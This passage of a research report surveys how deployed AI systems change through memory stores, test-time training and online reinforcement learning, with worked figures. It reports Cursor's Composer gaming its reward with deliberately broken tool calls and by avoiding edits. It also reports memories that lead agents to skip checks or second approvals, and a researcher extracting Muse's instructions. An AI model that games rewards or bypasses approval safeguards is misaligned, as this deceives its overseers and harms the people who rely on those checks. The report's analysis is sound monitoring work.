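On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, success rates rose with all three models tested, and the agents needed fewer steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, went from 8.8 steps per task to 7.4. When the system also made five attempts at each task and compared them before writing its notes, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate reached 56.3 per cent, partly because of the extra computing.

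The table shows results from these three systems in per cent. For Dynamic Cheatsheet, "without memory" means the full instructions with an empty memory.

| System | Model | Task | Feedback during the run | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | GPT-4o | Game of 24 | No correct answers | 19.0 | 99.0 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 mathematics competition | No correct answers | 36.7 | 50.0 |
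| ACE | DeepSeek-V3.1 | AppWorld (tasks in simulated apps) | Results of running code | 42.4 | 56.1 |
| ACE | GPT-5.1 | AppWorld, normal tasks only | Results of running code | 54.2 | 65.8 |
| ACE | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Labelling items in financial filings | Correct answers | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| ACE | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Labelling items in financial filings | No correct answers | 70.7 | 67.3 |
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Flash | WebArena | A model's own verdict | 40.5 | 48.8 |
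| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Pro | WebArena | A model's own verdict | 46.7 | 53.9 |
| ReasoningBank | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WebArena | A model's own verdict | 41.7 | 46.3 |

Zhang and colleagues compare ACE with each benchmark's default prompts, so some of the gain they report may come from better instructions, as it did in the early Dynamic Cheatsheet figures.

*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) goes further than ACE by adding a second level of learning, the "meta" in its title. The system revises both the entries in its store and the procedures it uses to write and organise them. The paper reports training 13.6 times faster than ACE, with 4.8 times fewer trial runs and higher accuracy on the training tasks. The system can also adjust how much it keeps, as the material it gives the model ranges from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. Speed and training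 accuracy do not measure how much the system improves on new tasks, so the before-and-after scores in the table are more informative on that question.

These results seem to conflict with *Continual Learning Bench*, where simply accumulating material worked better than dedicated memory systems. Suzgun and colleagues found nearly the reverse on the mathematics competition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 26.7 per cent when its prompt contained the full history of earlier questions and answers, against 50 per cent with a curated memory. The models and tasks differ, so both findings can be correct. Newer models may handle a long, unedited history better, in which case experiments on models from 2024 overstate what careful note-keeping adds today.

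### Feedback and wrong notes

The two rows on financial filings are probably the most relevant to an analysis model. The system has to choose among 139 labels for figures in XBRL filings, a format that attaches a standard label to each reported figure. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved by 6.0 percentage points when it was given the correct label after each answer, but the same procedure made it 3.4 points worse without those labels. GPT-5.1 and two other models improved by between 1.1 and 3.9 points without correct labels. On a related task, calculating with figures from filings, DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 11 points without being given any correct answers.

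Zhang and colleagues also ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on these filings. Without correct answers, it scored below the plain model in every case, by 2.4 to 10.8 points on the labelling task. They were testing a competitor to their own system, but the result fits the earlier pattern. In the Game of 24, a program can check whether an expression equals 24, and in AppWorld, code either runs or fails, but a wrong label in a filing is hard to tell from a right one.

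Weak feedback does more harm to weak models, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model judges its own answers, approves 90 per cent of the correct ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, and saves every answer it approves. If it answers 70 per cent of questions correctly, then 63 per cent of all its answers are correct and saved, while 12 per cent are wrong and saved, so about one saved entry in six is wrong. If it answers only 30 per cent correctly, the figures are 27 and 28 per cent, and more than half of the saved entries are wrong. Suzgun and colleagues explain the small and uneven gains of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, in much the same way, saying that it produced too few correct solutions to fill its memory with useful ones.

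A wrong answer can also be stored and later retrieved as support for the same mistake. Suppose another repair firm uses the same abbreviation, WU, but counts twelve units to the hour. Its report lists 24 WU at £60 an hour, so the labour costs £120. The search program fetches the stored case, which correctly gives ten units to the hour for the first firm, but the model applies it to this one and answers £144. If nobody checks the invoice, the system may save this answer as a second worked case. The next time this firm sends a report, the search finds two cases that use ten units to the hour, including one about the same firm.

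Occasional bad notes seem to do limited damage as long as good ones keep arriving. In a test on the filings, Zhang and colleagues instructed the reflector to write harmful lessons at regular intervals while ACE built its store from training examples with correct answers. Accuracy was 78.3 per cent with no harmful lessons, 76.1 per cent with one at every fifth step, and 70.7 per cent with no store at all. It fell below the no-store level, to 66.7 per cent, only when the lesson at every step was harmful. The result is less reassuring for the insurer, because the mistake about work units would be systematic and correct answers would often be missing.

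### Shared and private stores

A gain spreads faster when many people use the same store, because one person's correction helps all the others. Suppose the insurer has 40 analysts, each of whom receives a report with work units at random, about once every 20 working days. With private stores, each analyst's system makes the mistake once before it has the note, for a total of 40 mistakes. After 20 working days, about 25 of the 40 analysts (63 per cent) will have the note. With a shared store, the first such report arrives after half a working day on average. If someone corrects that answer, the correction is available to all 40 analysts from the next question onwards.

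If each of N users meets a situation λ times a day on average, the expected wait for the first occurrence is 1/λ days for one user and 1/(Nλ) days for the group. The system can therefore change faster when a supplier connects more users to one store. The same is true of many copies of an agent working in parallel. Chen and colleagues mention teams of agents that pass plans and findings to each other through shared material.

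A supplier can also copy a filled store into a new installation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on AppWorld, ACE scored 56.1 per cent when it began without a store and 59.5 per cent when it began with one built from training tasks. A branch of the insurer that opens in October could therefore start with everything the other branches had stored since March. The benefit is less certain if the new installation runs a different model. Suzgun and colleagues had mixed results when they transferred memories from larger models to smaller ones. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* reports that performance drops 4 to 7 per cent less than with earlier methods when its stored material is moved from a strong model to a weak one.

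Wrong notes also reach everyone who uses the store. The mistaken case about twelve-unit hours would affect one analyst in a private store and 40 in a shared one. With private stores, however, a tester who opens a new account starts with an empty store and will not see a gain that long-standing users already have.

### Memory in commercial products

Companies have sold assistants with some form of memory for well over a year. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) described an early version, in which the Meta AI assistant could remember that a user had said they were vegan and later suggest suitable recipes. The feature mostly stored facts about the user. Agents that do longer tasks now keep memories too. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) names OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code as examples.

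Meta released its newer product, an agent called Muse, in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as learning from conversations and improving as it goes. Most of the detail about how it does this comes from outsiders. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it* reports that a security researcher, Karan Joshi, got the agent to copy out its instructions, which include an hourly process that can write a page on every person in the user's life. Thomas's *Muse*, an article on a French technology site, relays a separate analysis by the developer Peter James. James examined one installation, so his description may not fit every user's. In that installation, the agent kept daily logs and a summary of facts, preferences and commitments. Background tasks checked new information against the original messages and filed it in a searchable memory, with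 references to the conversations it came from.

If these accounts are accurate, the store changes even when the user is inactive. Tom's Guide reports that each user's data sits on a separate virtual machine, which Meta says other users and agents cannot reach. Something that one person's Muse learns should therefore not spread to anyone else's through the store. Meta also trains its models on users' interactions unless they opt out (Meta, 2026), so a gain could eventually reach everyone through a new model.

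On 12 October 2026, Meta released two models for such agents, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) says they have "Active Memory", the ability to carry what matters to a user across conversations and recall the details relevant to a task. The Indian Express reports Meta's claim that the feature retains context for weeks or months. Developers can already use Muse Wonder, and Meta plans to bring it to the Muse agent, starting with paying subscribers.

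The published evidence for Active Memory comes from Meta. Business Today's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Wonder* reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 0.86 out of 1 on Meta's internal recall tests. Clubic's *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d’IA « frontier »* describes MemoryBench, a test Meta designed. The test uses conversations of 64,000 to 100,000 tokens that include irrelevant exchanges and details that contradict or update earlier ones. Another language model marks the answers. By Meta's account, Muse Wonder did better than three competing models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Meta had not adapted its prompts or tools to those models.

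Conversations of that length would fit in the context windows of many current models. A high score is evidence of good recall but does not establish that a store filled over several months makes the agent better at its work. To test that, Meta or a buyer would need to compare the same model's performance on the same tasks with a full store and an empty one.

### Memories that affect the wrong task

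Stored notes can also change how a system uses its tools. When a model calls a tool, it has to choose settings, such as how thoroughly to check data before merging two catalogues. Dabas and colleagues found in May 2026 that irrelevant memories about a user's private life could shift these choices. In one scenario, an agent with a stored memory that the user skims novels chose a quick check over a comprehensive one before merging a large product catalogue.

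They wrote 105 such scenarios, in fields including finance, law and healthcare, and ran each one under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no memories. In the second, it had neutral ones, which described ordinary events in the user's life. In the third, the memories were similar in length and detail but reflected a personal trait such as impatience, thrift or a taste for risk. Each scenario has a set of important settings. The *degradation rate* is the share of these that move from their no-memory value towards a worse one:

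r = (important settings that became worse) / (all important settings).

Drift is the share of important settings that worsen with biased memories minus the share that worsen with neutral ones. If biased memories worsen two of a scenario's four important settings and neutral memories worsen none, the drift is 0.5. Subtracting the neutral share removes any effect of just having memories in the prompt.

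All eight models drifted. Their degradation rates were 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and 0.38 to 0.83 with biased ones. A small proportion of biased memories in the prompt could produce nearly the full effect. The agents also drifted when three widely used memory programs controlled what was stored and retrieved. These programs often kept a preference but dropped its personal context, so a remark about holiday reading could reach the model as a general instruction to be quick.

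The scenarios are deliberate worst cases, so these rates do not estimate how often drift happens in ordinary use. A language model revised each scenario over up to four attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible. The scenarios also shared some vocabulary with the tool settings. When Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios to remove shared words, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85 per cent of the original drift, but GPT-5.4 showed only 41 per cent.

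To see whether real tools were vulnerable, the researchers scanned 6,062 tools in a public registry and flagged 608 as having settings that a personal preference might influence. They then tried to induce drift in 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and three of the unflagged ones. Applied to the whole registry, those rates suggest that a determined attempt could induce this kind of drift in about 14 per cent of the tools, although samples of 50 leave a wide margin of error.

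This kind of drift could cancel part of the insurer's gain. A system with more stored notes may have more information about repair firms but check fewer figures because an analyst once mentioned hating delays. The model hasn't lost any ability, because it chooses the better setting when that memory is absent. Dabas and colleagues tried warning the model in its prompt and filtering out irrelevant memories, but neither fully solved the problem.

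### Safeguards that weaken with experience

A store can weaken safety even if every entry comes from legitimate work. Chen and colleagues cite research in which experience from harmless tasks made agents less safe, both on websites and when controlling a body. They attribute the risk to reuse, since information that was acceptable in its original situation may become unsafe when the system keeps it longer, applies it more widely or gives it more authority.

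Suppose a manager at the insurer lets the system skip a second approval once, for a £300 claim, because a colleague is ill. The claim closes quickly, and the system records a success, with a note that skipping the second approval speeds up settlement. In November, the search program fetches the note for a £30,000 claim. Nobody has attacked the system, and the manager's decision was sensible.

How such systems choose what to keep can make this more likely. They tend to save whatever completed a task, and a shortcut around a safeguard often does. Chen and colleagues therefore separate an entry's usefulness from its authorisation. A record that an approach worked is evidence that it is useful, but does not authorise its use elsewhere. They suggest that a gradual build-up of such shortcuts could cause drift, but do not claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

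Blocking a bad action does not remove the stored entry that led to it. If the insurer's payment software blocks the £30,000 transfer, the note about second approvals remains in the store and may influence the next claim, perhaps through a tool without that check. Chen and colleagues found plenty of work on blocking harmful actions as they happen, but little on whether a repair still holds after the system resumes writing notes.

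## When does processing new data change the weights themselves?

In every system described so far, only the text around the model changes. *Test-time training* also changes some of the weights. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines it as updating weights during deployment, in response to the current query or session, without a separate training phase on prepared data.

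### One round of test-time training

Any report contains thousands of small exercises with their answers, because each token is the correct answer to the question of what follows the tokens before it. A program for test-time training can use them like this:

1. It takes the incoming text and selects the weights that may change.
2. It computes the *loss*, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability: L(W) = −log p<sub>W</sub>(x<sub>t+1</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t</sub>), averaged over the text.
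3. It takes one or more steps of gradient descent: W ← W − η∇L(W).
4. The model answers with the changed weights.
5. The program restores the old weights or keeps the new ones.

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the t-th token, η is the step size, and ∇L(W) lists how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases.

Suppose a single weight w, starting at zero, determines how a model continues the words "remove and". The next word is either "refit" or "replace", and the model gives "refit" the probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−2w</sup>), which is 0.5 at the start. One repair firm always writes "remove and refit". When the model processes this phrase, its loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69, and the gradient is −2 × (1 − 0.5) = −1. A gradient step with a step size of 0.5 moves w to 0.5, which raises the probability of "refit" to 0.73 and lowers the loss to 0.31. A second step raises the probability to 0.82.

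Changing every weight in a large model this way would be slow, so most designs change only a small part. A common choice is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a type of adapter that keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A together contain 131,072, less than 1 per cent as many. Deleting B and A restores the original model exactly.

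### Fast weights inside the model

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, use a part that transformers already have, the last weight matrix in an MLP. They call such matrices *fast weights* because they change while the model reads and the other weights don't. The software splits the text into chunks, and 512 to 1,024 tokens per chunk worked best. It processes each chunk with the current matrix, then changes the matrix before going on to the next one. The change is

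ΔW = η Σ v<sub>t</sub> z<sub>t</sub>ᵀ,

summed over the tokens in the chunk. The vector z<sub>t</sub> is what enters the matrix at token t, and v<sub>t</sub> is a vector computed from nearby tokens, including later ones.

If z is (1, 0), v is (0, 2) and η is 0.5, then ΔW has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). When later text produces the same z, ΔW adds (0, 1) to the matrix's output, which moves it in the direction of v. When later text produces (0, 1), ΔW adds nothing. The model has in effect stored what came after a certain pattern, and this affects its output when the pattern returns. Each term in the sum is a rank-one matrix, as in Dherin and colleagues' theorem about context, but here the computer actually changes the weights.

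Earlier designs mostly stored the current token. Feng and colleagues argue that storing the next token is more useful for a language model, and they prove for an idealised case that doing so raises the score of the correct next token while barely affecting the others. After further training to prepare it for these updates, a model with four billion weights did better on tasks with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens.

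*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) changes what the matrix stores. Its method, TTT-NTP, computes v from the model's internal vector at the next position, after the model has read the token there. Before the model answers, the program fits a single change to the matrix using up to 8,192 tokens from the end of the prompt. It restores the original matrix after each answer.

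They report gains on RULER, a set of artificial tests of finding information in long texts, and on LongBench-v2, a set of questions about real long documents. The RULER figures are averages over contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Gain on RULER (points) | Gain on LongBench-v2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.1 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.9 | – |

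The two papers disagree about the earlier method. When Ouyang, Cai and Hu gave it the same data and computing as their own method, it did no better than the released models on RULER. They were testing a rival method, but they also compared several choices of v under matched conditions. Storing the next position's vector beat three ways of combining neighbouring positions by at least five points at every length, so what is stored seems to matter a good deal.

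Both methods require further training before deployment, so a customer who can only use a finished model through a supplier's service could not add them. Comparing a model that uses either method with the released model also mixes the effect of that training with the effect of the updates made during reading.

### Training on examples written for one question

A program can also have the model write its own training examples. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, called QueST. For each question, the model writes five similar problems with solutions. The program trains a new adapter on them, usually for ten steps, and the model then answers the original question. For example, when asked to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), the model wrote an exercise on (9 − 4x) + (6x − 11).

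Six models each gained 5.8 to 7.2 points on average across seven mathematics tests. Qwen3-4B rose from 55.2 to 70.8 per cent on one set of 500 problems. Some of these gains may come from presenting answers better. The version of Qwen3-8B with extra training for use as an assistant started at an average of 24.7 per cent, well below the 42.0 per cent of the model it was built on, which suggests that something other than mathematical ability was lowering its score.

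*Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that trains a model only when it is uncertain, as measured by the gap between the scores of its two best actions. If the scores are 0.90 and 0.05, the agent acts at once. If they are 0.48 and 0.45, the model first writes one example similar to the current case, and the program trains an adapter on it before the agent acts. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.48 points across four tests of tool use. In a variant, a stronger model writes the example, so new knowledge can also come from outside the model. The program restores the original weights after every case.

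Neither method would explain the insurer's rise from 120 to 146 correct answers if it had been running since the acceptance test, because any improvement it made to the answers would be as large on the first day as on the 180th.

A long task gives a model more to learn from. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) train an adapter every five steps while an agent works, and reset it when the task ends. The training text can be the agent's own messages, what it observes, or a summary of its progress. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 50.7 to 55.7 per cent when it trained on its own messages.

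Such an agent writes part of its own training material, so training can reinforce a failing approach. If it keeps trying the same locked door, it produces more text about that door, and training on this text makes another attempt more likely. Wang and colleagues found that failed attempts were more repetitive from early on. To correct for this, they give repeated phrases less weight in the loss. A phrase that has already appeared three times in earlier updates counts a quarter as much as a new one, subject to a minimum weight. Without this correction, training during the task helped in some settings but had no effect or did harm in others.

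### When the change stays

If a program restores the weights after each query, the same model handles the first accident report and the ten-thousandth. The results of the insurer's acceptance test still apply if the staff ran it with test-time training switched on. If an adapter lasts for a whole task, the staff would also need to test long tasks, because a single short question would never trigger the improvement.

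However, the algorithm doesn't require the program to restore the weights. If the program keeps w at 0.5 in the "remove and refit" example, the model will lean towards "refit" in reports from every firm, including those that write "remove and replace". It will then differ from the model the staff tested, whether or not anyone logs the change. The model may learn the same amount whether the program restores the weights or keeps them, and the software could differ by only one setting.

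Fast weights can change and revert in memory without affecting the weights file. A lasting change may also be in a separate adapter, so comparing only the main file would miss it. Someone checking for drift has to compare everything the software loads before answering.

Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RPMem*, built a memory meant to last. After each session, an encoder turns the conversation into a block of numbers, q, whose size does not depend on the length of the session. A *gate* then mixes this block into the accumulated memory h:

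h<sub>new</sub> = z × h<sub>old</sub> + (1 − z) × q.

The gate sets z between 0 and 1 for each number in the memory. If z were always 0.9, the first session's share of the memory would fall to 35 per cent after ten more sessions. The gate has learned from examples which information tends to be useful later, so it can keep some of that information much longer. A decoder turns the memory into a LoRA adapter, and the model answers with that adapter in place. All the gradient descent happens before deployment, so each new session requires only a calculation.

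Because the memory is separate from the main model, an engineer can move it to a different model and retrain only the decoder. A supplier could therefore replace the model, record the new version correctly, and still deliver a system that retains everything it learned from the insurer's reports. The change log would show the date of the replacement but not what the system had retained.

An adapter like this also complicates Barez's point that weight changes are hard to reverse. Someone can easily remove the whole memory by deleting the adapter, but removing a single client's report is hard because the gate has blended it with every other session.

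### What learning costs the rest of the model

Researchers call the overwriting of earlier learning *catastrophic forgetting*. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, compared three places to put new learning in one model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has an unusual component, a table of 320 million rows that stores vectors for short runs of tokens (*N-grams*). For each token, the software looks at the last two or three tokens and fetches 16 rows. Changing a row therefore affects only texts for which the software fetches that row.

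The model learned to produce the correct forms of words in seven languages (Northern Sami, Navajo, Armenian, Gulf Arabic, Albanian, Macedonian and Amharic), one at a time in a fixed order. Wu gave each method the same 5,000 examples per language. One method changed only the rows of the table, another trained a single adapter throughout, and another trained a new adapter for each language and then merged it into the weights.

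Wu measured how far the model's internal vectors moved on ordinary mathematics and programming problems, which were not part of the training. The measure is the size of the change divided by the original size:

r = ‖K<sub>after</sub> − K<sub>before</sub>‖ / ‖K<sub>before</sub>‖,

where K holds the vectors for all the test inputs. A vector that goes from (3, 4) to (3, 5) has changed by 1/5, or 20 per cent.

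| After seven languages | Before training | Table only | One adapter throughout | New adapter per language, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal change, mathematics | – | 26% | 97% | 64% |
| Internal change, programming | – | 15% | 39% | 35% |
| Mathematics problems solved, of 128 | 71 | 68 | 32 | 94 |
| Mathematics answers with no readable result | 56 | 59 | 96 | 33 |
| Programming problems solved, of 64 | 51 | 55 | 52 | 55 |
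| Correct word forms across the seven languages | – | 56.9% | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Average loss on the first six languages since learning them (points) | – | 7.3 | 11.7 | 7.0 |

The size of the internal change was a poor guide to ability. The merged adapters shifted the model's internal vectors much further than the table did, yet the model solved 23 more mathematics problems than before. Training on word endings had taught it no mathematics, but the number of unreadable answers fell by exactly 23. With the other two methods, unreadable answers rose by about as much as correct answers fell. Training on short, tidy answers had probably changed how often the model finished in a form the marking program could read. An organisation that tracked only the mathematics score would have recorded a large gain in one case and a steep fall in another.

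The language results show forgetting more directly. When the shared adapter had just learned Navajo, the model answered 23 of 64 Navajo test questions correctly. After the adapter had learned five more languages, the model answered only eight correctly. With the table, the model seemed to forget less, but partly because it had learned less, getting only six of the Navajo questions right at its best. Forgetting was closely related to how far the internal vectors had moved on the forgotten language's own questions (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means identical order). A general test of mathematics or programming would therefore have missed most of the forgetting.

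Wu concludes that a model that learns continually should write new knowledge only to the table, mainly because, if updates never stop, the harm from growing internal change will eventually outweigh any benefit. With the table, internal change on mathematics reached 25 per cent after the first language and stayed near that level, because later updates largely cancelled earlier ones. With the shared adapter, it more than doubled. But the experiment covered only seven languages, in one order and with one random seed. The merged adapters gave the best results on the tasks, and their internal change had fallen from 76 to 64 per cent by the end. For a system that learns a few things a year, the evidence favours merging over the table.

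A change to the table is not automatically reversible either, since ordinary training overwrites the original rows. Wu's *Delta N-gram* (2026) addresses this by leaving the table as it is and keeping all changes in a separate patch, Δ. A small network reads the new text and proposes a target v and a gate β for each row involved. In the simplest case, the patch on a row becomes

Δ<sub>new</sub> = Δ<sub>old</sub> + β(v − Δ<sub>old</sub>).

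If the patch starts at zero, the target is 4 and the gate is 0.5, the patch becomes 2 after the first reading and 3 after the second. Clearing the patch restores the original model, and each user can have a separate patch.

This method retains the little it learns. On the same seven languages, later learning reduced accuracy by less than one point, but the model answered 12 fewer of the 448 test questions correctly than it had before reading any of the examples. On news stories, a memory of earlier coverage made the actual next token about 7 per cent more probable on average. Roughly two thirds of that benefit remained when the memory came from an unrelated story, so most of it depended little on the facts reported.

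### Reading a text compared with training on it

A full context window and a change of weights can have the same effect on one answer, but an organisation's choice between them matters for questions that the text does not answer directly. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave models the same facts either in the context window or through fine-tuning. The facts were invented, so earlier training could not supply the answers. The models made several kinds of inference more flexibly from context than from fine-tuning.

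Fine-tuned models are known to struggle with reversing facts they learned in training. A model trained on the sentence "Harlow Repairs is owned by Denby Motors" may be unable to say which firm Denby Motors owns, though it could easily answer if the sentence were in its context window. Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuned models managed some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. They also partly fixed the problem by having the model draw inferences from facts in its context window, then adding those inferences to the training data.

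*Delta N-gram* shows the same weakness more clearly. In a small test model, the patch kept all 16 facts after a second round of writing, whereas ordinary gradient updates to the table kept two to four. But when Wu rephrased the questions, the model did no better than with an empty patch. It had linked each answer to one specific wording, which would be of limited use to an analyst who phrases the question differently.

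Weight changes also take up no space in the context window, and the model does not have to find the relevant passage each time. This helps most when the history is long. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model could follow a user's stated preference after 70 unrelated exchanges. Qwen3-8B did so in 45.0 per cent of cases with the whole conversation in its context window, and in 72.4 per cent with the RPMem adapter. LightMem, a system that saves notes as text, reached 79.1 per cent. After 300 exchanges, RPMem was slightly ahead of LightMem, with 74.8 per cent against 73.5. Zhao and colleagues had trained the gate on examples from the same test collection, which may explain part of its success.

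The two can also work together. TTT-NTP keeps the prompt in the context window while changing the weights, so its gains add to whatever the model gets from reading. Text also lets an insurer's analyst trace a statement to a page in a report, an advantage that test scores don't measure. An adapter holds only numbers, so an analyst can't trace its contents this way. Zhao and colleagues themselves recommend stored text when a question calls for exact evidence and its source.

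### Products that learn from live use

Most of the methods above exist only as research. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes how businesses normally accumulate logs and documents while the system is often no better on day 500 than on day one. S&P Global (2026) reported in February that most deployed generative systems do not update their weights while answering.

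The clearest exception is Cursor, a company that makes a programming editor. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. As Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning on which suggestions people accept. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an expected reward of

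0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. The method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to put new weights into service quickly. It took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate, so the total number accepted was about the same as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. That is closer to a change in propensity than to a new capability, though programmers would notice it.

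Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

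This is very frequent retraining rather than test-time training, since the weights do not change while the model answers, but the effect for a customer is much the same. At the fastest rate, Composer could go through more than 800 sets of weights in six months under one name. Cursor must keep some record of these versions to test and release them, but a customer's own log would not show them unless Cursor passed the information on. The tests before each release mainly check that nothing has become significantly worse, so an unexpected gain in some unwanted ability would not count as a failure.

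Learning from users also produced unintended behavior. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the number of edits was falling, and changed the reward. A similar product for insurers, trained on whether analysts keep its conclusions, might learn to avoid drawing conclusions in difficult cases.

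There is much less evidence of this for general-purpose frontier models. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that Elon Musk confirmed weekly upgrades to xAI's Grok 4.20 in March. The post does not establish that live use changed the weights, since weekly upgrades could come from many kinds of work. Musk's company has since acquired Cursor. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company described Grok 4.5 as "trained alongside Cursor", but released it in July as a new model with its own name.

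No developer's own account reviewed for this period contradicts Transformer's January statement that frontier models' weights are frozen, but that statement cannot establish what every company was doing by October. Freezing the weights also doesn't prevent slower learning, such as Meta's training of new models on users' interactions, but those new weights would arrive with a name and date that a customer can log.

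## Does new material create an ability or bring out one that was already there?

The insurer's system now correctly answers eight questions it got wrong in its acceptance test, all about contradictory witness statements. Its notes may have supplied something the model lacked. The ability would then be acquired, meaning that it depends on something the model or system gained later. Or the model may have had the ability all along, and the test failed to bring it out. Researchers call an ability *latent* if the model has it but ordinary use or testing does not reveal it.

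If the model already had the ability, every other customer's copy has it too, and the acceptance test understated what the model could do from the start. If the system acquired the ability from accident reports, the test was accurate at the time, and only installations with similar material have gained the ability.

*Elicitation* means trying to bring out the best a model can do. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes eliciting a capability from creating one by whether further training makes behaviour already within the model's reach more likely or extends that reach. The training method alone does not determine which of these happens. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what it already does. Similarly, the insurer's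 staff cannot tell which happened just by finding out whether the notes or the weights changed.

The difference between creating an ability and bringing one out is also a matter of degree. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of answering a hard question correctly. On a single attempt it will nearly always fail, but in 50 independent attempts it has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>). If a stored note raises the chance per attempt to 90 per cent, the system becomes reliable at something it could already do occasionally.

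*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found a similar pattern for single facts in a model fine-tuned to match medical terms with their identification codes. The model learned a code fastest if it already had some knowledge of it that its normal answers did not reliably reveal. Very fast learning is therefore a hint that an ability was latent. Final accuracy is a poorer guide, because two models can reach the same accuracy through different mixtures of new learning and forgetting. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) identifies the same problem with accuracy and loss curves, and proposes measuring how many bits of information about the task end up in the weights.

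### Signs that an ability was latent

A simple check is to give the system something that cannot contain the missing knowledge. In an invented example, the insurer's staff write 40 new questions about contradictory witnesses and ask the same model to answer them under four conditions.

| What the system receives | Correct answers, of 40 |
|---|---|
| The set-up from the acceptance test, with an empty store | 12 |
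| The same, plus a general instruction to list each witness's claims and compare them | 22 |
| The same as the first row, plus notes of similar length about burst pipes | 13 |
| The system's own notes on accident reports | 30 |

The general instruction accounts for ten of the 18 extra correct answers, which is good evidence that the model already had much of the ability. The notes about burst pipes make almost no difference, so the gain doesn't come from simply having notes in the prompt. The model seems to need the accident notes for the remaining eight answers, but a better instruction might have produced them too, so failure with a generic prompt is only weak evidence that an ability is absent.

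Researchers have run an extreme version of this check by training models with random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are correct and so cannot teach a model mathematics. Random rewards still raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews this research, also reports that two other model families improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition.

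Why random rewards improved the model's scores is still in dispute. One proposal is that the training algorithm amplified the model's existing habit of reasoning in computer code. Another is that the model had seen the test before. When researchers gave it 60 per cent of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), only correct rewards produced steady improvement on newly made calculations. A third proposal is that the gain came from the starting model's general strength, since some models from other families also gained. On any of these accounts, the random rewards brought out something already in the model, though if that was a set of remembered answers, it was hardly an ability to do mathematics.

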